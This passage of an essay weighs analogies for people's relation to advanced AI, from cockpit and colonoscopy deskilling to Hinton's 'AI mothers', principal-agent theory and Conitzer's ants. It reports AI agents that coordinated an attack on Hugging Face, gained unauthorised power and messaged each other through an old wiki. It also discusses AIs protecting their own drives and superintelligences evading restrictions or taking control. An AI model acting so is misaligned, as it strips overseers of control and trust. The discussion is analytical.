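Thirty years later, researchers at NASA and two Californian universities tested how automation had affected pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who averaged about 17,800 hours of flying experience, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different systems. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even though only two of them ever practised with all the automation off.

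They had much more trouble with the thinking the computers normally did for them. Only one of the 16 completed the navigation test without a significant error.

| Task | Pilots who had trouble |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio navigation equipment | 1 of 16 |
| Recognise the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Diagnose a faulty heading indicator | 7 of 16 |
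| Avoid coming close to a stall when all the airspeed readings were wrong | 15 of 16 |

Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong with their instruments, but around a third did not compare a faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit.

The experimenters also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Those whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep these skills depends on whether they follow what the computer is doing. This is plausible, but weaker navigators may also daydream more. The study was small, and nobody had tested the same pilots before they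 began to rely on automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and never recovered, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Yet flying has become far safer as cockpits have become more automated, though better engines, weather forecasts and warning systems account for some of the improvement. People can lose part of a skill and still be better off, and few passengers would choose to return to the cockpits of the 1960s.

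### A study of 19 doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, is a common measure of a doctor's performance. AI can mark possible growths on the screen, and in a review of 20 randomised trials it raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

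Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done with the AI off. Four Polish centres had introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the AI.

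| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The last row shows that doctors with AI did no better than they had before it arrived. They may not have done worse either, because the difference between those two rates was not statistically significant. If doctors' unaided performance had also declined in the earlier randomised trials, those trials would have overstated AI's usefulness.

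The study is observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, and the researchers had no record of how long the examinations took. The patients in the two periods also differed, although adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. Detection fell furthest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

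According to Healthcare in Europe (2025), an editorial published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. "Deskilling" may not be quite the right word, because someone with decades of practice is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI. If so, the decline might be easier to reverse than the pilots' loss of navigation skills. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that it has no established remedy.

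### Handing over judgement in conversation

Pilots and doctors hand over technical tasks, but users of AI assistants can also hand over decisions about whom to trust or whether to leave a partner. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

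They use "disempowerment" to mean something narrower than losing influence over what happens to you. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a company wants to clear a forest and someone asks an AI about it. The AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about forests, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view. In the last case, she still knows what she thinks, but submitting the comment goes against it.

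A single conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What Claude found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that someone had adopted false beliefs and acted on them | 0.048% |
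| Signs that someone had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Fewer conversations had severe potential to distort value judgements or actions than to distort beliefs, but each kind still made up more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for such distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Some users sent a romantic message that Claude had written, then returned to say that the message "wasn't me".

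These rates are low, but very many people use the product. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received a higher share of positive ratings than average, so a company that trained its AI to please users in the short term might make the problem worse. This gives some support to Davidson's worry that customers would choose an AI that flatters them.

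The study covers only one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person who gradually stops making decisions. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could be that close and still confuse moderate with severe. The study would also miss some harm, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never tell Claude. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users, or just in the kind of user who leaves a rating.

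The behaviour in the study is a long way from society losing control, and most users were nowhere near giving up their own judgement. But the study shows that some people hand over personal decisions without pressure from a competitor or employer.

### AI research supervised by people

AI companies are now handing part of their own work to AI. Anthropic says Claude "led" less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, and nobody outside the company has checked the figure. OpenAI reported that its agents had needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to a September article by Help Net Security.

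The two figures measure different things and could both be right, since an agent can lead a project and still occasionally need someone to rescue it. They suggest that people are still needed for much of this work but that their share of it is shrinking fast. Neither figure measures how often supervisors catch serious mistakes.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much code at Anthropic that human review now limits progress. Anthropic compares this to *Amdahl's law*, the principle in computing that when one stage of a process speeds up, the other stages limit the overall speed. Suppose a program takes 80 hours to write and 20 to review. If AI cuts the writing to 2 hours, the whole job takes 22, and review accounts for 91% of it. A manager who wants to go faster can then do little except shorten the review. The reviewers would be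 looking for rare mistakes in a huge amount of mostly correct code, which is close to the kind of watching that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain.

Anthropic hopes to stay on a path where people keep control of the direction of the work while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Each employee would then be responsible for the work of at least 100 people today. Employees could choose the goals, but they would have to trust most of the details or ask another AI to check them, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

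### Losing a task and losing authority over it

Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can go where she wants just as well as before. Similarly, a restaurant owner who can't cook can still change the menu. She loses no authority as long as she can tell when the food is bad and find another chef.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, illustrate the difference. In both, software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. The captains had full legal authority over their aircraft but could not regain control in time, and 346 people died. Boeing had not mentioned the software in the pilots' manual before the first crash. Society still had control over whether the model flew. Regulators around the world grounded every 737 MAX, and the United States did not let it carry passengers again for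 more than a year and a half.

The regulators could do this because they did not depend on the software they were judging. Investigators could read the flight recorders and work out what had happened, and most airlines had other aircraft to fly. But American regulators had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees, and the regulators did not catch the problem until people had died.

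Experts disagree about whether people will keep this kind of control over AI. In 2022 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology experts and others about the year 2035. Of these, 56% expected that designers would not let people easily control most decisions made with the help of technology, while 44% expected that they would. The respondents were not a random sample, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT.

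Evidence from cockpits and clinics supports one part of the passenger analogy. People who only monitor a machine tend to pay less attention and may become less able to take over, even when they are highly trained and lives depend on them. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that they must also lose authority, since chess federations, hospitals and aviation regulators still decide what the machines are used for. But in all these cases, people outside the task could judge the results without relying on the same machine. If regulators came to need AI to understand AI, they would become monitors too and have the same difficulty paying attention, and there would be nobody else to take the AI out of service.

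## Infants and shareholders: the weaker party that is still served

A newborn baby does not understand what the adults around it are doing and could not stop them, but its mother still gets up at night when it cries. Shareholders who could not run an airline still collect dividends from one. Some researchers offer cases like these in reply to the gorilla and zoo analogies, because the less able party gets what it needs from the more able one.

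### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In August 2025, Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that companies would fail to keep AI submissive. He thought much smarter systems would get around any restriction, and might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" instead, so that it would still care about people after it became more intelligent than they are. He said a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

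An AI that could rewrite its own code might delete its maternal instinct. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports Hinton's answer that a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Russell's coffee machine protects its off-switch for the same reason. An agent that cares about something has a reason to prevent changes that would stop it from caring. An AI would have the same reason to protect an instinct that came out slightly wrong, so developers might have only one chance to get it right.

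Hinton has since become more explicit about who would be in charge. In an interview that Zhao (2025) describes, he said that humans would be the babies, not the masters, and that technology leaders would probably resist the idea. According to TechCentral.ie, he also said that we need AI mothers instead of AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he told a 2026 conference in Toronto that only AI mothers could protect people from rogue AIs, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". That October he told The Telegraph that humanity would be "toast" unless AI cared about people. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers still have no reliable way to make AI care about people.

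In September 2026, he said that a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people because "that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). This is hard to square with the idea that the baby controls the mother. If the remark is right, a motherly AI would respond to human distress but still make most of the decisions.

### Li's objection and LeCun's alternative

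Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his 2025 talk that this was the wrong way to frame it. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity or choose to. When the two shared a stage at the same conference a year later, she called AI a rapidly evolving tool (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

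Li and Hinton therefore disagree about both what AI will be and what people should want. If AI remains a tool, nobody needs to be its baby. If it becomes able to take control, Li's objection is still a reason to dislike the arrangement, much like Sparrow's complaint about a kind master, but it doesn't show how to avoid it. At the 2025 conference, Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a third approach, building collaborative relationships between people and AI.

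Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own idea. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* quotes him as wanting to hardwire AI so that it can act only to complete objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. He calls this "objective-driven AI", and in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard, he presented it as a route to systems that can plan and yet remain steerable. The system would predict the results of each possible plan, score them and choose the plan with the lowest total:

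total cost = cost of falling short of the task + penalties for breaking guardrails

Suppose a kitchen robot carrying a knife can walk straight past a child or go around the table. The direct route might have a task cost of 1 and a penalty of 100, and the longer route a task cost of 3 and no penalty, so the robot goes around. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of LeCun's guardrails, which range from not running people over to empathy and subservience to humans.

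The two proposals differ most on subservience, because Hinton expects a superintelligence to escape it. An empathy drive could also go wrong. According to *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, LeCun has suggested a drive that would make a machine feel "good" when it perceives joy in nearby humans. A machine could satisfy this drive by making people happy, but also by drugging them.

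### Whether the instinct would carry over

Mothers' care for their young has a long evolutionary history, and mammals have been producing milk for roughly 200 million years. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative:

*r* × *B* > *C*

*B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely the two are related. *B* and *C* are measured in surviving offspring. For a mother and child *r* is 1/2, so selection favours the sacrifice if the child gains more than twice what the mother loses. AI systems share no genes with people, so if they competed and copied themselves, kinship would not preserve their concern for humans. That concern would last only if developers or customers kept favouring the systems that had it.

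A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has hatched in its nest, even when the chick has grown much bigger than the warbler. Davies, Kilner and Noble found in 1998 that the chick gets fed partly by calling so fast that it sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers. This helps Hinton's case a little, because it shows that a parent can care for something that is not its own. But the warbler is responding to a sound, and the cuckoo has already pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. Developers who trained an AI to respond to signs of human distress could make a similar mistake and produce a system devoted to those signs rather than to people's welfare.

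Futurism's *Mommy Issues* objects that mothers partly learn to care and that scientists dispute the existence of a maternal instinct. That might help Hinton's argument, since developers could teach an AI what parents learn. Abraham and colleagues scanned the brains of new parents in 2014 and found that a region that helps keep parents alert to danger responded to babies in much the same way in mothers and in fathers who were the main carers. This finding also weakens TechCentral.ie's complaint that Hinton's proposal is sexist because it treats care as feminine. His wording is open to that complaint, but his argument would work just as well with fathers.

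Parental care also depends on circumstances. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy described how mothers in many societies have abandoned or killed babies when they had too little food or help. An AI with an equally strong instinct might still sacrifice people if it were fighting a rival for survival. Hinton wants AI to care more about people than about itself, which is more than evolution has reliably produced in mothers.

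A devoted mother responds to her baby's needs but still makes the decisions. Its crying affects when she sleeps, but she decides what it eats and which country it lives in, and she has it vaccinated even if it screams. Most parents want their children to stop needing them. A child gradually takes over its own decisions, and may one day make decisions for its mother. According to one of Hinton's slides in Toronto, AI should want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential", which suggests that humans, as the child, would never catch up with AI. Babies are therefore good evidence that a powerful party can serve a helpless one, but humans under AI might remain helpless permanently.

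### How owners keep managers loyal

LeCun has also used adult institutions as an analogy. In posts quoted in Dupré's article *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he wrote that most people have no trouble leading others who are smarter than they are, and that political, business and military leaders often have cleverer advisers. Unlike a baby, these leaders give orders and expect their advisers to carry them out.

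Economists call the person who gives the task the *principal* and the person who carries it out the *agent*. The *principal-agent problem* is that the agent has interests of his own and usually knows things that the principal does not. Suppose a woman owns a company and hires a manager for a project that will earn $1 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It has a 50% chance of success if he coasts and an 80% chance if he works hard. Hard work is unpleasant enough that he would want $30,000 for it. She can see whether the project succeeds but not how hard he works, so she offers a bonus of *b* dollars for success. He will work hard if

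0.8*b* − 30,000 ≥ 0.5*b*

which means that *b* must be at least $100,000.

| | Manager coasts, no bonus | Manager works hard for the bonus | Owner can watch him work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings | $500,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected payment to manager | $0 | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Left for the owner | $500,000 | $720,000 | $770,000 |

The manager expects $80,000 for work that he would have done for $30,000. The extra $50,000 is an *agency rent*, which he gets because the owner cannot see what he does. This costs her money, but she is still $220,000 better off than if she had let him coast.

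Pay is only one of the owner's remedies. The law forbids her manager to take the company's money for himself, other managers would like his job, and she can dismiss him. A shareholder in a large company has weaker versions of the same powers. She votes for directors who can sack the chief executive, and she can sell her shares to someone who might replace the whole management. Voters have elections, courts and opposition parties eager to point out the government's mistakes. Shareholders and voters don't need to know how to do the job, as long as they can tell when it has gone badly.

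These remedies sometimes fail. Executives at the energy company Enron owned a lot of its shares, which gave them a reason to keep the price high. They did so partly by hiding the company's debts. The shares fell from about $90 in 2000 to less than $1 in late 2001. Courts later sent several executives to prison, which was possible because investigators could understand the accounts once they had them.

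The common law also has rules for agents, including a duty of loyalty. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies both the economic theory and the common law of agency to AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He considers them robust frameworks for many of the problems these systems raise. This is easiest to accept for a system that books flights, because its user will soon find out if it booked the wrong one.

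### Hanson's reply to Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson used this research to argue against Christiano's slow catastrophe, in which AI pursues measurable goals until people can no longer influence where society is going. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019), he reads Christiano as predicting that smarter AI agents would take so much in agency rents, and serve people so badly, that people would be worse off than without them. Hanson finds no support for this in economics. He thinks rents probably grow roughly in line with the value of the work. In the example above, doubling both the project's earnings and the cost of effort would double the manager's rent to $100,000 and also double the owner's gain.

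He adds that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and therefore as clever as possible, and still find modest rents. They have found many things that make agents harder to manage. Hanson's list includes hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another, but not greater intelligence.

Some items on the list seem to describe AI quite well, though. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face. Intelligence may also make it easier for AI to hide its actions. But AI is easy to copy, and competition between copies might reduce rents if they did not collude.

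In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson examined Hanson's argument. After a long search and talking to several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. When economists model a perfectly clever manager, they normally give him an owner who is at least as clever. We can therefore learn little from their models about a large gap in intelligence.

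The models also usually assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The owner in the example designed her bonus for a manager who could either coast or work hard. Suppose he finds a way to move $5 million from the company's account to an untraceable one. No bonus she would consider could match that. She would be relying on a court to find him and make him pay, and economists generally assume that courts can enforce contracts. If an AI could outwit the police and judges too, then law, dismissal and rivals would all fail at the same time.

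Carlier and Davidson think that people would promptly stop using AI if they could not enforce agreements with it. One of their readers doubted this, since people might not notice in time. Hanson replied that critics can always complain about a theory's assumptions, and that real employers are often unaware of what their employees might do. He had claimed only that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why. That demand is reasonable, and much of Hanson's case holds, while people can still check AI's work. A superintelligence would differ in a way relevant to the models, because nobody could judge what it did or remove it.

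Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't need unusually high rents. If every manager saved and invested his $50,000 a year, each owner would still be glad she hired one, but the managers would eventually own a large part of the economy. Christiano worries that AIs could gradually gain influence in this way and that some would then use it against people. Economists study how large an agent's rent will be, but they do not try to predict what he will do with the money. Carlier and Davidson point out that if an agent spent his earnings on a gun and shot his principal, the harm to her would not count as an agency rent.

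### Regents and guardians

Hanson asks his readers to imagine a rich 12-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing people to manage the kingdom. He doubts that the child would do worse with cleverer advisers. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) with examples of child rulers whose advisers had deposed them. Edward V of England was also 12 when he became king in April 1483, with his uncle Richard as Lord Protector. By July Richard was king, and Edward and his younger brother were in the Tower of London, where they soon disappeared.

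Other regents gave power back. Louis XV became king of France in 1715 at age five. His regent, the Duke of Orléans, would have inherited the throne if the boy had died. He kept Louis alive and ended the regency in 1723, when the king turned 13 and came of age. Part of the difference may have been character, but Orléans also governed among nobles and judges who knew the date his authority would end.

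A few examples on each side cannot establish how risky regents are. In a comment on Armstrong's post, a reader suggested comparing how often advisers depose child rulers with how often they depose adult ones. Equal rates would be some evidence that a gap in wisdom does not make delegation more dangerous, but the comparison would cover no gap larger than the one between a child and an adult.

A guardian for an old person with dementia is a closer match in one respect, because the old person will not grow out of needing one. Courts appoint guardians to manage a person's money and medical care, and sometimes to decide where the person lives. Most guardians are probably honest, and many are relatives. But in 2010 the US Government Accountability Office examined 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. In Nevada, a professional guardian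 named April Parks took control of the lives and savings of old people, some of whom could still manage by themselves. In 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison.

| Weaker party | Abler party | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Baby | Mother | Relatives, social workers, courts |
| Shareholders | Managers | Directors, courts, buyers of the company |
| Voters | Officials | Voters, courts, rival parties |
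| Child monarch | Regent | Nobles, or the monarch on coming of age |
| Old person with dementia | Guardian | Relatives, a judge |

The people in the right-hand column are about as capable as the more capable party, and in several rows the weaker party could do nothing without them. Parks's victims could not have stopped her alone. Relatives complained, journalists investigated and prosecutors read her records. For humans under a superintelligence, the only outsiders about as capable as it would be other AI systems, and people would need some reason to trust them.

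### What ants would have asked for

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, supposes that ants had somehow managed to align humans with the ants' interests, as ants understand them, just as people hope to align AI with human ideas of what matters. He asks what the ants could have told these loyal humans to do, and tells the story through seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants.

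| What the humans must do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Carry out tasks that ants understand | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but never develop science, and disease destroys colonies |
| Get satisfaction from killing anteaters, by any means | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to kill them |
| Study freely, but act for the ants only as before | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it |
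| Give information only | They tell ants where food is, but cannot explain infection |
| Act only in ways that ants would recognise | They steer infected ants away from the colony, but may not use an antifungal |
| Protect the ants without changing anything ants hold sacred | They fill the galaxy with laboratories that keep ants safe in unchanged hills on Earth |
| Do what ants would want if they understood | A council argues over theories of this and sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

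Ants could have asked for food, bridges and dead anteaters, but not for an antifungal, because they don't know that fungi cause disease. They also could not have forbidden anteater farms. The farms resemble King Midas's wish, except that Midas understood his mistake as soon as he tried to eat, while Conitzer points out that nobody could explain an anteater farm to an ant even afterwards. Tight restrictions prevent this kind of disaster but also rule out most of the help that humans could give.

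Conitzer acknowledges that the comparison is badly broken in some ways, since ants did not create humans. He thinks this does not matter because he is asking what successful alignment would look like, not how to achieve it. A more serious doubt is whether people would be like ants. Humans have language and science, and an AI might be able to explain almost anything to someone willing to spend years on it. Conitzer takes this possibility seriously but sees no grounds for confidence in it. He notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after developing it.

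He suspects that many alignment researchers have a less extreme AI in mind, perhaps one far better than people at a few things, and thinks their work may suit that case well. People supervising such an AI would be more like shareholders than ants, because they could still recognise a bad result.

Conitzer thinks that if an AI were as far above people as people are above ants, much would depend on whether there are objective facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and act on them without needing guidance. But people might not like what it found. He imagines it concluding that humanity should gradually die out and make way for a society of lizards.

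The seventh arrangement is the closest to Hinton's, because a good mother also does what her baby would want if it understood. But she has the advantage of having once been a baby herself, whereas nobody on the council has ever been an ant. Her child will also be able to read about measles one day and decide whether she was right to have it vaccinated, while the ants will never be able to check the council's conclusions.

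## General objections to reasoning from analogies

Hinton's babies and Conitzer's ants both depend on a far more capable party that is devoted to them. Hinton's comparison makes this dependence look like humanity's best hope, while in most of Conitzer's stories the arrangement goes badly wrong. When two reasonable comparisons lead to such different conclusions, it is fair to suspect that writers first decide what they think about AI and then choose an analogy that fits.

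### An analogy for every conclusion

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, makes this complaint in detail. One of his examples is Ajeya Cotra's comparison, on a podcast, of developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, but it could tear someone's face off as an adult, however carefully people raise it. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows a well-raised mind could still turn out dangerous, but he sees no reason to think it is a better guide than the retriever to how likely that is.

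Barnett makes a similar point about comparisons with evolution, such as Carlsmith's example of contraception. He prefers to compare training an AI to one person's learning over a lifetime. He cites the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who argues that each modern brain starts afresh and learns from modern surroundings, so modern people are not ancient people whose behavior changed in a new environment. Contraception is therefore a poor example of a trained system misbehaving when its circumstances change. This objection weakens that use of the comparison, but not Carlsmith's simpler point that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another.

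Barnett thinks people use analogies to explain a concept, to give a picture of something, or to estimate from similar cases how often something happens. He objects to the first two only when someone mistakes them for arguments. The third can be evidence, but only if the writer looks for all the similar cases, including unwelcome ones.

A collection of historical precedents posted on LessWrong in January 2026 leaves out cases that point the other way. It describes thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong and gives several precedents for each, from Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs to cancer. To show that hired soldiers can turn on their employer, it cites the Praetorian Guard, which auctioned the Roman throne, and the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenaries who marched on Moscow in 2023. It doesn't mention hired soldiers who stayed loyal, such as the Swiss Guard, which popes have employed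 since 1506. When an imperial army sacked Rome in 1527, 147 of the Swiss Guard's 189 men died defending Clement VII.

Suppose rulers have hired 2,000 forces strong enough to overthrow them. There would be 100 betrayals if 5% of those forces turned on their employers and 1,900 if 95% did. A writer could list ten betrayals in either case, so the list gives almost no information about which rate is right.

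The collection also has the more modest aim of answering people who dismiss worries about superintelligence as fantasy. One clear precedent is enough for that, so a one-sided list does no harm. But the author repeatedly claims that superintelligence poses a "significant risk" of catastrophe, which depends on how often such things happen. The author wrote the collection with extensive help from AI and could presumably have asked it for an equally long list of alliances that held.

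Writers also differ in how they treat mismatches in an analogy. The collection mostly considers differences that make AI look worse. Cortés had a modest advantage over the Aztecs, while a superintelligence would have an enormous one. The collection comes closest to the objection that humans design AI when it discusses the Janissaries, soldiers whom the Ottomans took from their families as boys and raised to be loyal to the sultan. The Janissaries later killed one sultan and blocked another's reforms. They are a good precedent for a failure to instill loyalty, though the failure took generations and a later sultan destroyed the corps in 1826. The collection concludes that AI need only follow the same underlying pattern as its precedents, which makes it hard to say what difference would count against any of the analogies.

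*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* treats differences more carefully. It pairs each paragraph about biological risks with one about AI, and finds the differences more compelling than the similarities. A reader who disagrees can see which pair to dispute. This matters in practice because, according to the post, comparisons between the two risks have directly inspired policies.

One of Barnett's readers complained that his picture of AIs "born directly into our society" and shaped to fill human roles implicitly compared them to children. Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument. Another reader asked what he would use instead of analogies, since nobody has a working theory of how future AI will behave. Extrapolating from today's AI also assumes that the future will resemble something familiar.

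A third reader thought it pointless to ask whether AI is more like an alien or a pet overall, because an analogy only has to support the particular point someone is making. Shakespeare could compare someone to a summer's day even though people and days differ in most ways. The reader seems right, and this suggests a use for Barnett's retriever. People bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years, but nobody has done this with chimpanzees. Considering both animals therefore raises a better question than considering either alone. Does training an AI resemble breeding a tame animal, or only raising a wild one?

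### A rival species or a normal technology

Gorillas, zoo animals and pets all live under another species, so comparing humans to them casts AI as a species too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They criticize optimists and pessimists alike for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which both changed the world. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

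Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on distinguishing *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, its ability to change the world around it. An AI that can write flawless instructions for a bank transfer can't move money without access to an account. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies this distinction as central to the disagreement. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will also be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping it under control. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions and regulation can keep a capable system from becoming powerful. For instance, a hospital could let an AI recommend drug doses but not order them, or install a circuit breaker that cuts the system off when it behaves unusually.

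They also dispute that intelligence explains human dominance. Like Henrich, they credit accumulated knowledge and tools instead, but they conclude more hopefully that AI, as one more tool, can increase people's power rather than compete with it.

In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he is glad that people study existential threats from AI. But he thinks more capable models will take decades to have their effects on society because there are so many bottlenecks along the way. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalls someone in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and predicting that robots would be building skyscrapers on it within eighteen months.

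"Normal technology" is a comparison too, so the same objections apply to it. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell explains that "normal" means comparable to electricity and the internet, in contrast to more extraordinary claims about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also had to choose which past technologies to compare AI with. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is not a big enough precedent. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to work that needed brain power, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced that as well.

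*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that AI's effects could arrive gradually without AI being continuous with earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues would agree, since the disempowerment they describe could spread as slowly as any normal technology.

The attack on Hugging Face made the distinction between capability and power harder to maintain, because OpenAI's agents used their capability to get power that nobody had given them, though better isolation might have stopped them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) respond to the attack and to later revelations about OpenAI's agents, some of which had used an old wiki to exchange messages and attacked a software repository. They present their view as a middle ground between the views of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, and observe that the safety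 community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment. They evidently do not think the incidents refute their framework.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that the framework holds only if there is no discontinuity, for example from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. The choice between the two pictures would then depend partly on how well AI can do AI research. An August 2026 essay, listed in *At a glance* on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, reported from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude led that month looks more impressive, but both findings could be correct, since an AI may be good at leading well-defined projects before it can handle open-ended ones.

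### The people who already hold power

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days. They argued that the harms of AI are already happening and result from decisions by people and companies. Their examples included exploited workers, the use of people's data without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and distracts from these harms. They called for regulation that holds builders accountable for what they build.

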